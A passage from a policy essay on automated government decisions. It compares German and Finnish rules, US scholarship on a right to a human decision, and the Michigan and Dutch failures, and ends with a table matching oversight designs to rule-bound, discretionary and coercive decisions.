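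German tax law, for example, lets software issue an assessment alone, but an official must handle the return if the taxpayer writes an explanation in a designated free-text field. Such a field would have let the woman described earlier explain her sister's loan before the software counted it as income. The tax office must also have staff check a random selection of returns, which can reveal errors that its risk filters miss.

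Under Finnish legislation in force since May 2023, an authority may automate a decision only by applying rules that people have written in advance on the basis of the law. This excludes models that learn their own criteria. An official must first consider any question that needs individual judgement. Anyone who does not get what they asked for must generally be able to request a free review by an official. The authority must tell people that a decision was automated, and must formally adopt and publish its decision to introduce the system.

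These laws satisfy part of Green's second stage by having parliament approve a type of decision instead of a particular tool. They also remove the incentive to employ someone just to press a button. With suitable safeguards, they fit the GDPR's exception for decisions authorised by law.

Two lines of American scholarship support the view that a right to a human decision is not always better than a right to a machine decision. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that existing constitutional and administrative law could accommodate machine learning, as long as officials choose the goals and remain in control. Due process depends partly on the risk of error, so an algorithm may serve it better than a less accurate official. Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), pointed out that human decisions can also be opaque, biased and inconsistent. He preferred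 a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, with the state required to ensure its accuracy and fairness. Green cites Huq and accepts that a general right to a human decision may be unwise, but maintains that a person must make ethical and contextual judgements.

The finding that bail judges mostly did worse than an algorithm supports Huq's comparison. But his alternative right is hard for one person to enforce, because a single refusal does not show whether a system is well calibrated. Enforcement depends on audits and published error rates, which many agencies do not yet provide.

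Michigan's experience is a strong argument against relying on review by request, because most of the people wrongly accused of fraud by its computer system never appealed. A finding of fraud requires proof of intent, so German or Finnish law would probably not have allowed a machine to decide those cases. But even a simple rule can give wrong results when the data are wrong, and people may not object to those either. An authority that automates refusals should therefore have staff re-examine a random sample of uncontested refusals.

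### Which design suits which decision

| Decision | Example | Suitable design | Evidence needed before general use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-bound | Child benefit at a fixed rate | Software decides under an express statute, and an official reviews on request | Test cases with known answers, and checks of the data |
| Discretionary | Care for an older person, or whether to investigate a report of neglect | An official decides and can depart from the tool in either direction | A trial showing that officials decide better with the tool than without it |
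| Coercive | Arrest or detention | An official needs independent evidence before acting on the tool's output, and an elected body approves the tool | Error rates in real use, and proof that officials corroborate the output |

The case for full automation is strongest in the first row, where a reviewer can only confirm the result and so adds little but delay. It is stronger for grants than for refusals, since a person who gets what they asked for rarely needs a hearing. But a mistaken grant can still do harm if the agency later demands the money back, as happened to Dutch parents.

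Discretionary decisions require the most evidence about how officials use the tool, because its accuracy alone does not show this. Institutional oversight cannot replace the official in these decisions, since a legislature that allows a score to inform home-care assessments cannot know in advance which applicant will soon be unable to walk.

For coercive decisions, the main safeguard has to work before anyone acts. Green's ban on police face recognition would prevent wrongful arrests based on false matches, but police would lose useful leads. Detroit's rule against arrests based solely on a match is a reasonable alternative only if someone outside the police checks that officers follow it, because many American departments broke similar rules.

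Some decisions fit more than one row. Legal rules may determine when a benefit stops, and stopping it may still leave a family unable to pay the rent. The agency can let software calculate the entitlement, but an official should hear from the family before the payments stop.
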